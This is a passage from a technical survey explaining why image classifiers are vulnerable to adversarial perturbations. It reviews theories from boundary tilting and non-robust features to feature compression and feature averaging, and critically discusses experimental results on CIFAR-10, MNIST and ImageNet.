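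The curve has to bend to pass the A and B points on different sides, so this account requires some nonlinearity, but only a little, because the slope of the curve is never more than 0.016. An attack on a B point goes up and an attack on an A point goes down. If the manifold itself curves, the attack direction also changes from image to image.

Haldar and colleagues offer a reason why training might leave the boundary too close to the data. Their example is telling birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies a lot and is usually enough to tell them apart, but the smallest birds have shorter wings than the largest insects. The presence of a beak hardly varies within either group and separates them completely. They call high-variance features like wing length "on-manifold" and low-variance features like the presence of a beak "off-manifold".

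Gradient descent uses one step size for all the weights, and it has to be small enough for the weight on the high-variance feature, because the loss curves most in that direction. The weight on the low-variance feature therefore changes slowly. Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps this weight needs to converge grows with the square of the ratio of the two standard deviations. If wing length has 100 times the standard deviation of the other feature, the other feature's weight can take on the order of 10,000 times as many steps. The proof covers logistic regression and two-layer linear networks on an artificial data distribution, so this mechanism does not require nonlinearity either.

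To see how slow convergence affects distances to the boundary, suppose insects have a first coordinate between −10 and 1 and a second of −0.5, and birds have a first coordinate between −1 and 10 and a second of 0.5. The best boundary is x₂ = 0, which is 0.5 away from every animal. The boundary x₁ + 2.2x₂ = 0 gives the second feature too little weight. It still classifies every animal correctly, but the smallest bird is only 0.04 away from it. A large bird at (5, 0.5) is 2.5 away, which is further than it was from the best boundary. If birds are spread evenly over their range, a perturbation of length 0.3 can fool only about 6% of them. Slow convergence therefore explains why borderline cases are fragile, but it can explain why attacks succeed on nearly every image only if nearly every image is a borderline case.

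The theory predicts that ordinary training should produce robust networks if it goes on long enough. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under PGD kept rising. It rose faster with an optimizer that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, networks trained with that optimizer reached about 80% on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% with a limit of 8/255.

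These figures need checking with a stronger attack, because the 2024 experiments used only PGD. The 60% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues quote for adversarial training, which would be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples. Training for hundreds of epochs after the loss has reached zero also tends to make the logits very large, which can make PGD stall. Running AutoAttack would test whether PGD stalled here.

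Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, as described earlier, found that longer training had the opposite effect. Haldar and colleagues saw no improvement from longer training in networks with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales the hidden values. The published version of their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), keeps both the claim about longer training and this exception.

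This account also leads to advice that is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's. They found that fitting the training data too closely put too much weight on low-variance directions, so they recommend more regularization. Haldar and colleagues think that networks put too little weight on such directions, so they recommend training longer. Both could be right about different low-variance directions, since a beak distinguishes the classes and the second coordinate in the tilting table doesn't.

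### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Tilted and dimpled boundaries both favour perturbations that leave the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold at roughly a right angle, but that others lie on it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) conclude from these on-manifold examples that brittleness away from the manifold can't be the full explanation.

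Tilting doesn't account for the second kind. In the table above, an attacker who must stay on the line x₂ = 0 has to move a distance of 3 for any value of k. An adversarial example on the manifold is a plausible image that the network gets wrong, so it resembles an ordinary test error, except that an attacker searches for it near a given image, whereas a test set contains such images only by chance. A network could make few errors of this kind and still be vulnerable to small perturbations in every direction that leaves the manifold.

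The distinction is hard to apply to photographs, because nobody has an exact description of their manifold. Researchers who search for adversarial examples on the manifold approximate it with a generative model, and any error in that model can make a perturbation appear to stay on the manifold when it doesn't.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observed in 2018 that vulnerability grows with the number of directions that leave the data manifold. If these directions were the only cause, removing them should make classifiers robust. But Haldar and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which reducing the dimension of the data with principal component analysis didn't have the expected benefit.

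### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Random noise in many dimensions has very little of its length in any one direction, so it rarely crosses even a nearby boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance h from the input. A perturbation crosses it only if its component straight towards the boundary is larger than h. In two dimensions, a third of random perturbations of length 2h cross it. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation crosses it only about once in 70 million tries, even with length 10h. A perturbation straight towards the boundary needs only length h to reach it.

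Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that the chance of a random perturbation crossing the decision boundary falls exponentially as the dimension grows. They start with a flat boundary and then extend the results to curved ones, so the contrast between noise and attacks doesn't depend on nonlinearity. However, the data must lie some distance from the boundary. In a variant of their model where this distance shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, random perturbations keep a constant chance of crossing.

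They also measured the contrast in trained networks. For each image that a gradient attack could fool, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the attack. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs. For the three smaller datasets the networks distinguished two classes at a time, and the table gives medians over pairs of classes, in percent of test images:

| Dataset | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by noise: 2× | 5× | 10× |
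| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| GTSRB | 77.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1 | – | – | 1.4 |

An image counts as fooled by noise if any of the 2,000 tries succeeds, so the success rate of a single perturbation is far lower than these percentages. As the theory predicts, noise fools the smallest share of images on ImageNet, whose images have by far the most dimensions.

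However, the flat model doesn't fit the numbers closely. For CIFAR-10, it predicts that perturbations ten times as long fool about 0.003% of images in 2,000 tries, but the measured rate was 40.6%. For the 784 pixels of Fashion-MNIST, it predicts almost no successes at five times the length and 99% at ten times, while the measured rate rose only from 13.4% to 57.4%. One likely reason is that the experiment measured the distance to the boundary along a single attack direction, which can overestimate the shortest distance by different amounts for different images. Boundaries that curve towards the image would also make the noise more likely to fool the network.

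Adding random noise to inputs is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples or to train networks to resist them. Even when Sutton and colleagues added large noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks remained about as vulnerable to attack and lost a lot of accuracy. None of this explains why the boundary is close to the data, which the theory assumes.

### How many directions an attacker needs

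An attacker who can search only part of the input space falls between one limited to a single random direction and one free to choose any direction. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues studied this case in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They picked a random subspace for each image, for example by choosing a random subset of pixel values, and ran PGD with the perturbation restricted to that subspace. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

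When an attack was restricted to a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, its success rate depended only on ε·(d/n) for an ℓ∞ budget ε, and only on ε·√(d/n) for an ℓ2 budget ε. An attacker who controls 10% of the pixel values therefore needs ten times the ℓ∞ budget, or about 3.2 times the ℓ2 budget, to succeed as often as one who controls all of them. At a fixed budget, the success rate fell substantially only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions.

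Both rules follow from a linear classifier with weights w. An ℓ∞ attack can move its score by ε‖w‖₁, as shown earlier, and the weights on a random 10% of the pixels have an ℓ1 norm that is on average 10% of ‖w‖₁. An ℓ2 attack can move the score by ε‖w‖₂, and the weights on the same pixels have an ℓ2 norm of about √0.1‖w‖₂.

Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for the explanation that networks are locally linear in many dimensions. But they note that several theories predict the same scaling, including some that start from the geometry of the boundary. The fit shows that the distance to the boundary within a random subspace grows as it would for a flat boundary, but not why the boundary is close. The rules also don't cover subspaces chosen based on the network, such as the seven directions per image that Johnson and Rim computed on MNIST.

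### More pixels, smaller changes

Earlier experiments on image size enlarged small images, which adds pixels but no information. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues instead shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026). They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food (Food-30) and artificial images that the network had to attribute to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They trained 192 networks, with and without defences, and looked for the smallest perturbations that would make the networks misclassify 90% of the images they had classified correctly.

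They report the mean squared change per colour value. For the most robust networks, it fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB as the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels. Since the number of values grew 39-fold, the total length of the perturbation can behave quite differently. Converting the results for ResNet-50 gives:

| Dataset and training | Typical change per value, 64 → 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 |
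| --- | --- | --- |
| Food-30, ordinary | 0.0037 → 0.0013 | 0.41 → 0.91 |
| Food-30, adversarial | 0.018 → 0.0075 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, ordinary | 0.0026 → 0.0002 | 0.29 → 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, adversarial | 0.0072 → 0.0005 | 0.80 → 0.32 |

If the extra pixels only repeated their neighbours and the classifier averaged over them, as with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the change per value would stay the same. If the ℓ2 norm of the gradient stayed constant, as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theory of random weights, the total length of the change would stay the same and the change per value would fall by a factor of 6.25. On the food images, the change per value falls by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, which is between these two cases. On ResynthDB it falls more than in either case, perhaps because networks identify a generator by faint traces that survive only at high resolution.

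The number of inputs to the network can't be the only factor. One of the four architectures, based on the image encoder CLIP, resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the encoder always receives the same number of values. But it also became easier to attack as the original images grew. A larger original image gives the attacker finer control over what the encoder receives.

A family of theorems about high-dimensional space seems to offer an explanation. In the cube of all possible images, almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the volume, a property called concentration of measure. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues used it to prove a result for any classifier, linear or not, and even for a perfect one. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, an image from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of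 ε with a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest probability density of the class. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1 and the probability would be 99.3% for ε = 1, however many pixels there are.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For the seed images at 32 × 32 pixels, the box's volume was about exp(−0.8n) on average, so U is at least exp(0.8n). The formula then gives a useful guarantee only for ε above about 28, while the typical distance between two random points in the cube is 22.6. At higher resolutions the classes occupied an even smaller share of the cube. The boxes may be too small, because the researchers had only 300 original seed images per class and added altered copies. But the estimate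 would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the guarantee to be useful.

So the theorems don't establish that adversarial examples are inevitable for natural images, even though larger images made attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. They also found that forcing one particular wrong answer takes a larger perturbation than forcing any wrong answer, but the difference shrinks as resolution increases, so a high-resolution image is close to the decision regions of all the classes.

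### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues try to explain this closeness by the size of those regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any noise image that the network classifies as a cat with a probability above the threshold.

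To sample from the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and take gradient steps that raise the probability of the class until it passes the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of points in two ways.

The participation ratio of the cloud is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along its principal directions. If the cloud has equal variance along four directions and zero variance along the rest, the ratio is 4. If it has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of 99 others, the ratio is only 3.9, because a single direction dominates.

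The second estimate compares each point's distance to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2⁻ᵈ. This is half the time on a line but only about 0.1% of the time in ten dimensions, so the observed ratios indicate d. With too few samples the method underestimates high dimensions, so the values for networks are lower bounds:

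| Set of images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

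CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, gave similar results when a high matching score replaced the probability. At full resolution, its participation ratio was above 135,000, and it was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. Reaching the lower-dimensional manifolds from random noise also required a longer path. Nearly all samples from the manifolds look like noise to a person. However, in the network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognizable, and these classes had participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80.

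Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because the region a network assigns to a class fills so much of image space that every image is near it. They also conclude that no network can become robust without reducing the dimension of these regions. This explanation doesn't require nonlinearity, since a linear classifier can also assign a large part of image space to a class.

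### Does high dimension cause vulnerability?

Strictly speaking, the perceptual manifold of each of these networks has as many dimensions as an input has pixel values, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. If a network gives an input a probability of 0.95, it also gives slightly changed inputs probabilities above 0.9, so the manifold contains a small region around the input that extends in every dimension. The two estimates describe how the samples are spread out, which depends on how the search finds them.

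Every search starts from uniform noise, which has nearly equal variance in all directions. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the values for the ordinary networks. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the samples from ordinary networks have a flat frequency spectrum, like that of white noise. So the search probably changed the starting images only a little before the network became confident. If so, the high dimension mostly shows that a small, well-chosen change to a noise image can produce any class, which is already a form of vulnerability.

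For robust networks, the search must go further, and the samples lose more of the noise's variety. Part of the correlation between dimension and distance therefore comes from the method. However, Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances from natural images closely follow distances from noise across their models, which makes it less likely that the results apply only to noise.

A high-dimensional perceptual manifold isn't sufficient to make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose one class consists of nearly black images and the other of nearly white ones, and a linear classifier separates them by average brightness. Noise images have an average brightness close to 0.5, so brightening or darkening them slightly can make a steep enough classifier confident of either class. Both perceptual manifolds therefore have almost the full dimension, while the natural classes have almost none. Yet fooling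 the classifier on a black image requires raising the average pixel by about 0.5, which anyone can see.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim by modeling the class as an ellipsoid in 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But this result depends on the ellipsoid's radii, which are between 6 and 30. By their formula, a full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than a low-dimensional set. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

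The threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. At a threshold of 0.9, many natural images therefore fall outside the robust networks' perceptual manifolds. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant keeps every predicted class the same but changes which inputs pass the threshold, so it can change the estimated dimension.

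In the real networks, too, dimension can vary somewhat independently of robustness. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the frog value was close to that of a network with no robustness. The robust networks were trained to resist attacks, and such training could lower the dimension as a side effect of moving the boundary away from the images. Testing the causal claim would require lowering the dimension in some other way, for example by teaching the network to reject noise images, and then measuring whether attacks on natural images become harder.

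## Features that predict the label but are easily reversed

Geometric explanations describe a boundary that passes close to the data but only partly explain why training puts it there. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that training puts the boundary there because doing so makes the network more accurate. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class. A network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation. Tanay and Griffin attributed boundary tilting to overfitting, but learning these patterns isn't overfitting, because they also help the network classify new images.

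### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for a positive ρ, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image:

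E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some positive ρ but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages 0.02 and −0.02 in the same classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89, so the second coordinate is the better predictor. If an attacker can shift either coordinate by 0.1, the usefulness of the first can fall to 0.64 and that of the second to −3.6.

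### Why a faint pattern gets a large weight

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model of this kind, in which two Gaussian classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier predicts the label from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance. In the example, this gives 1/1 = 1 for the first coordinate and 0.02/0.0001 = 200 for the second.

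The classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% using the first coordinate alone. But at the class mean, the score is 1 + 200 × 0.02 = 5 and the gradient has length about 200, so a perturbation of length 0.025 reaches the boundary. The second coordinate's small variance makes it reliable but also gives it a large weight.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training in this model learns the same means but inflates the variances. A direction with true variance s gets the variance

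s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the attack budget. (The theorem holds for small budgets and a slightly simplified attacker.) For the two coordinates, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 at test time, the formula gives:

| 1/λ | Weight on second coordinate, relative to first | Distance from class mean to boundary | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 200 | 0.025 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
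| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 85.0% | 79.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 84.2% | 81.6% |

Adding 0.01 to a variance of 1 barely changes it, but adding 0.01 to a variance of 0.0001 makes it about a hundred times larger. A robustly trained classifier therefore stops using the second coordinate, which has the smaller variance, and loses the accuracy it provided. This loss isn't inevitable in every problem, since Ilyas and colleagues also give a data distribution where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds a fragile one.

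### Training on images without the fragile features

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to select them. On CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x.
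3. They gave the result the label of x.
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary test images.

The starting image has nothing to do with the label, so any feature that the robust network ignores should no longer predict it. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way with an ordinary network in step 2. The accuracies in percent were:

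| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the training method can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. The new network is still much less robust than the one that supplied the features. At this budget, the new network's accuracy was 77.3% on the altered training images and 62.5% on altered test images, so part of the lost accuracy comes from poor generalization and part from the difference between altered and ordinary images.

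Stronger attacks remove most of the robustness. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.6% accuracy after adversarial training and 2.0% after ordinary training on such a dataset. An ℓ∞ perturbation of this size can be seven times as long as the ℓ2 limit of 0.25, so the two results are compatible, but they show that selecting features in this way protects only against very small perturbations.

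### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether the fragile features are enough to classify ordinary photographs.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Use PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign the image to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
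5. Train a new network on these images and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

In the next-class version, every picture of a dog has the label "frog". A person who learned from this dataset would call dogs frogs. The new network instead called many frogs frogs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
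| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on the next-class version gave the answer that the visible content suggested, such as "frog" for a dog, on only 16.2% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbation must therefore have contained information about what frogs look like to a network, and the new network relied on this information more than on the visible dog.

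Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-target version. For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it uninformative, but an attack that moves each image slightly towards its new label creates a faint correlation that a network can learn from. A linear classifier limited to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images. After training on the next-class images, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the robust features in those images are associated with the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy from next-class training is therefore stronger evidence than the higher accuracy from random-target training.

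Another objection, from Eric Wallace, was that the new network might just be imitating the old one. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It must be learning the old network's features, which wouldn't help on ordinary photographs unless they predicted the class.

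The account also holds that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task learn similar non-robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images, adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures with higher test accuracy.

### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can avoid these features. His attack on a network f lowers the sum

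L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class),

where f₁, …, f₁₀ are ten networks of the same kind, trained from different random weights. The perturbation has to fool f while the other ten still recognize the image. He then tested whether it fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the next-class experiment with the results. On CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | After training: correct on ordinary images | After training: next class |
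| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran constructed perturbations that make a trained network f mistake dogs for frogs almost as reliably as ordinary adversarial perturbations do, but that contain nothing that helps to recognize frogs. When a new network was trained on these perturbed dog images, labeled "frog", it learned only their visible content and so classified ordinary dogs as frogs.

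He also built a dataset in which, he argues, no direction is fragile. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels requires the network's output to change steeply between nearly identical images, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise images.

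Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that fixing other faults therefore won't remove the vulnerability. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the case for a link between features and transfer, because his examples don't transfer and models trained on them learn nothing useful.

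They also replied that networks trained on the next-class images relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible content, but this point is less secure. It held in their experiment, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD the networks relied more on the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Which kind of feature a network relies on more therefore seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

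Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can build a non-robust feature that has the same value on all natural images, for instance by adding a term that is zero on those images and grows steeply elsewhere. The definition would then count a fault of the network as a useful feature of the data. Engstrom and colleagues conceded this, but noted that an attack on such a feature would change only the added term. A network trained on the next-class images would then learn the robust part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs, but the network in the experiment did not fail on them.

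### Other ways of learning from images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the 2019 method, then trained networks on them with supervised learning and with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on natural images.

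For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.79 with the robust dataset and 0.43 with the non-robust dataset. For the worst of the four methods, it was 0.79 and 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust dataset gave 0.65 with supervised training and 0.14 with diffusion, while the robust dataset gave 0.88 and 0.86. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, not real features of the images.

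This seems too strong, because a method trained without labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern in a picture dominated by something else, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly. Supervised training directs the network to it. The experiment does limit what "feature" can mean here, since the patterns predict labels but aren't part of a general description of the image that any method would discover.

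### How many adversarial examples use features?

By 2026 the dispute was no longer about whether both kinds of adversarial example exist. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. To test one perturbed image, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and average the copies' predicted probabilities. Their score is

(change in the average prediction from x to x + δ) / (typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes),

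with both quantities measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A score near 1 means that the copies see the perturbed image as a member of the other class, so the attack has changed a shared feature. A score near 0 means that only the attacked network reacts, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with very small perturbations were bugs. Above a certain perturbation budget, most attacks used features. In adversarially trained networks, this change happened at a much larger ℓ∞ budget, about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN, and bugs were rare at small budgets. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove bugs as well as discourage fragile features. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains networks to keep their loss low when their weights change slightly,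 protected mainly against bugs.

A separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by a method like Nakkiran's kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

However, the score measures whether copies of one architecture agree, and they can agree even when the data don't contain a feature. Convolutional networks respond strongly to single waves partly because of how convolution works, as described earlier. If all five networks share such a weakness, the score counts it as a feature. Comparing networks with different architectures would make the test stricter. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds.

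They also found that the robust datasets made with the 2019 method still contain non-robust features. This would explain why networks trained on these datasets are much weaker than adversarially trained ones, and it means the first 2019 experiment only partially separated robust features from non-robust ones.

Other work looks for non-robust features outside the usual attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unperturbed test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. That explanation is compatible with the 2019 definition, because a feature that predicts the label on average can still suggest the wrong class for a particular image.

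### Feature compression

In the 2019 account, the fragile features come from the data. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that the classifier causes the fragility by responding to only a small part of what distinguishes the classes.

Three training points, (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (7, 7, 1), each belong to a different class. The third is 7.7 away from each of the others, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point still classifies it correctly after any perturbation shorter than 3.8. A linear network that gives each point a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other two must use the third coordinate alone as its score for class 3, because that score has to be zero at the first two points. The two 7s account for nearly all of the third point's length but don't affect its score for class 3. A perturbation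 of length 0.59, almost entirely along the third coordinate, changes the network's answer.

Their first theorem generalizes this. It assumes d training points in d dimensions, with every coordinate drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution and a separate class for each point. The network again gives a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. With a probability that approaches 1 as d grows:

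- The distance between any two points is at least nearly √(2d), so the nearest-point classifier tolerates perturbations of up to about √(2d)/2.
- For each point, some perturbation shorter than a constant C changes the network's answer, however large d is.

The proof treats the network as linear. The score for one class cannot depend on any direction that the other d − 1 points span, so it depends on only one direction. A point has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction is a Gaussian number, typically around 1 in size. For d = 3,072, the proof's perturbation has a length of about 2, while the nearest-point classifier withstands perturbations of length up to 39.

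Gao and colleagues use the comparison to reject explanations of the network's fragility that rely only on the contrast between random noise and attacks. The nearest-point classifier is not fragile, yet it also tolerates random noise about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes its output.

The theorem depends heavily on having as many data points as dimensions. With half as many points and d = 3,072, the linear solution with the smallest weights tolerates perturbations longer than 25, which isn't far below 39. Gao and colleagues extend their results to deeper and nonlinear networks and to far more data points, under other assumptions about the data and weights. Calling this mechanism the "root cause" is still a strong claim, because its simplest proof covers a case where the network has only one possible solution.

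### When gradient descent averages features

Gradient descent can also arrive at a fragile solution when a robust one is available, as Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 for two-layer ReLU networks. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), Binghui Li and colleagues attributed such fragility to gradient descent's tendency to average features that a robust network would keep separate.

Suppose the data form k tight clusters, half in each class, whose centres μ₁, …, μₖ are perpendicular and have length R. In a two-layer ReLU network, one gradient step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs that switch the unit on. If the unit supports the positive class, its weights move towards all the positive inputs in this sum. With random initial weights, the unit is on for about half of the clusters, so its weights pick up components along many centres instead of just one.

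In the extreme case, the network has one unit for each class:

f(x) = ReLU(p·x) − ReLU(q·x),

where p is the sum of the positive centres and q the sum of the negative ones. It classifies every centre correctly. But an attacker can move a positive input by a fraction 1/k of each centre, away from the positive ones and towards the negative ones. The k small changes add up in p·x and q·x and bring the input to the boundary, although the perturbation has a length of only R/√k.

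A robust network has one unit, ReLU(μⱼ·x − R²/2), for each cluster. It adds the outputs for positive clusters and subtracts those for negative ones. The threshold R²/2 keeps a unit off unless the input's component along that cluster's centre exceeds R/2, so many small changes no longer add up. This network tolerates any perturbation of a centre shorter than R/2, the length at which an attacker can switch off the one active unit. No classifier can tolerate more than R/√2 at every centre, because that is half the distance between two centres. For 100 clusters, the averaging network tolerates 0.1R and the robust network tolerates 0.5R.

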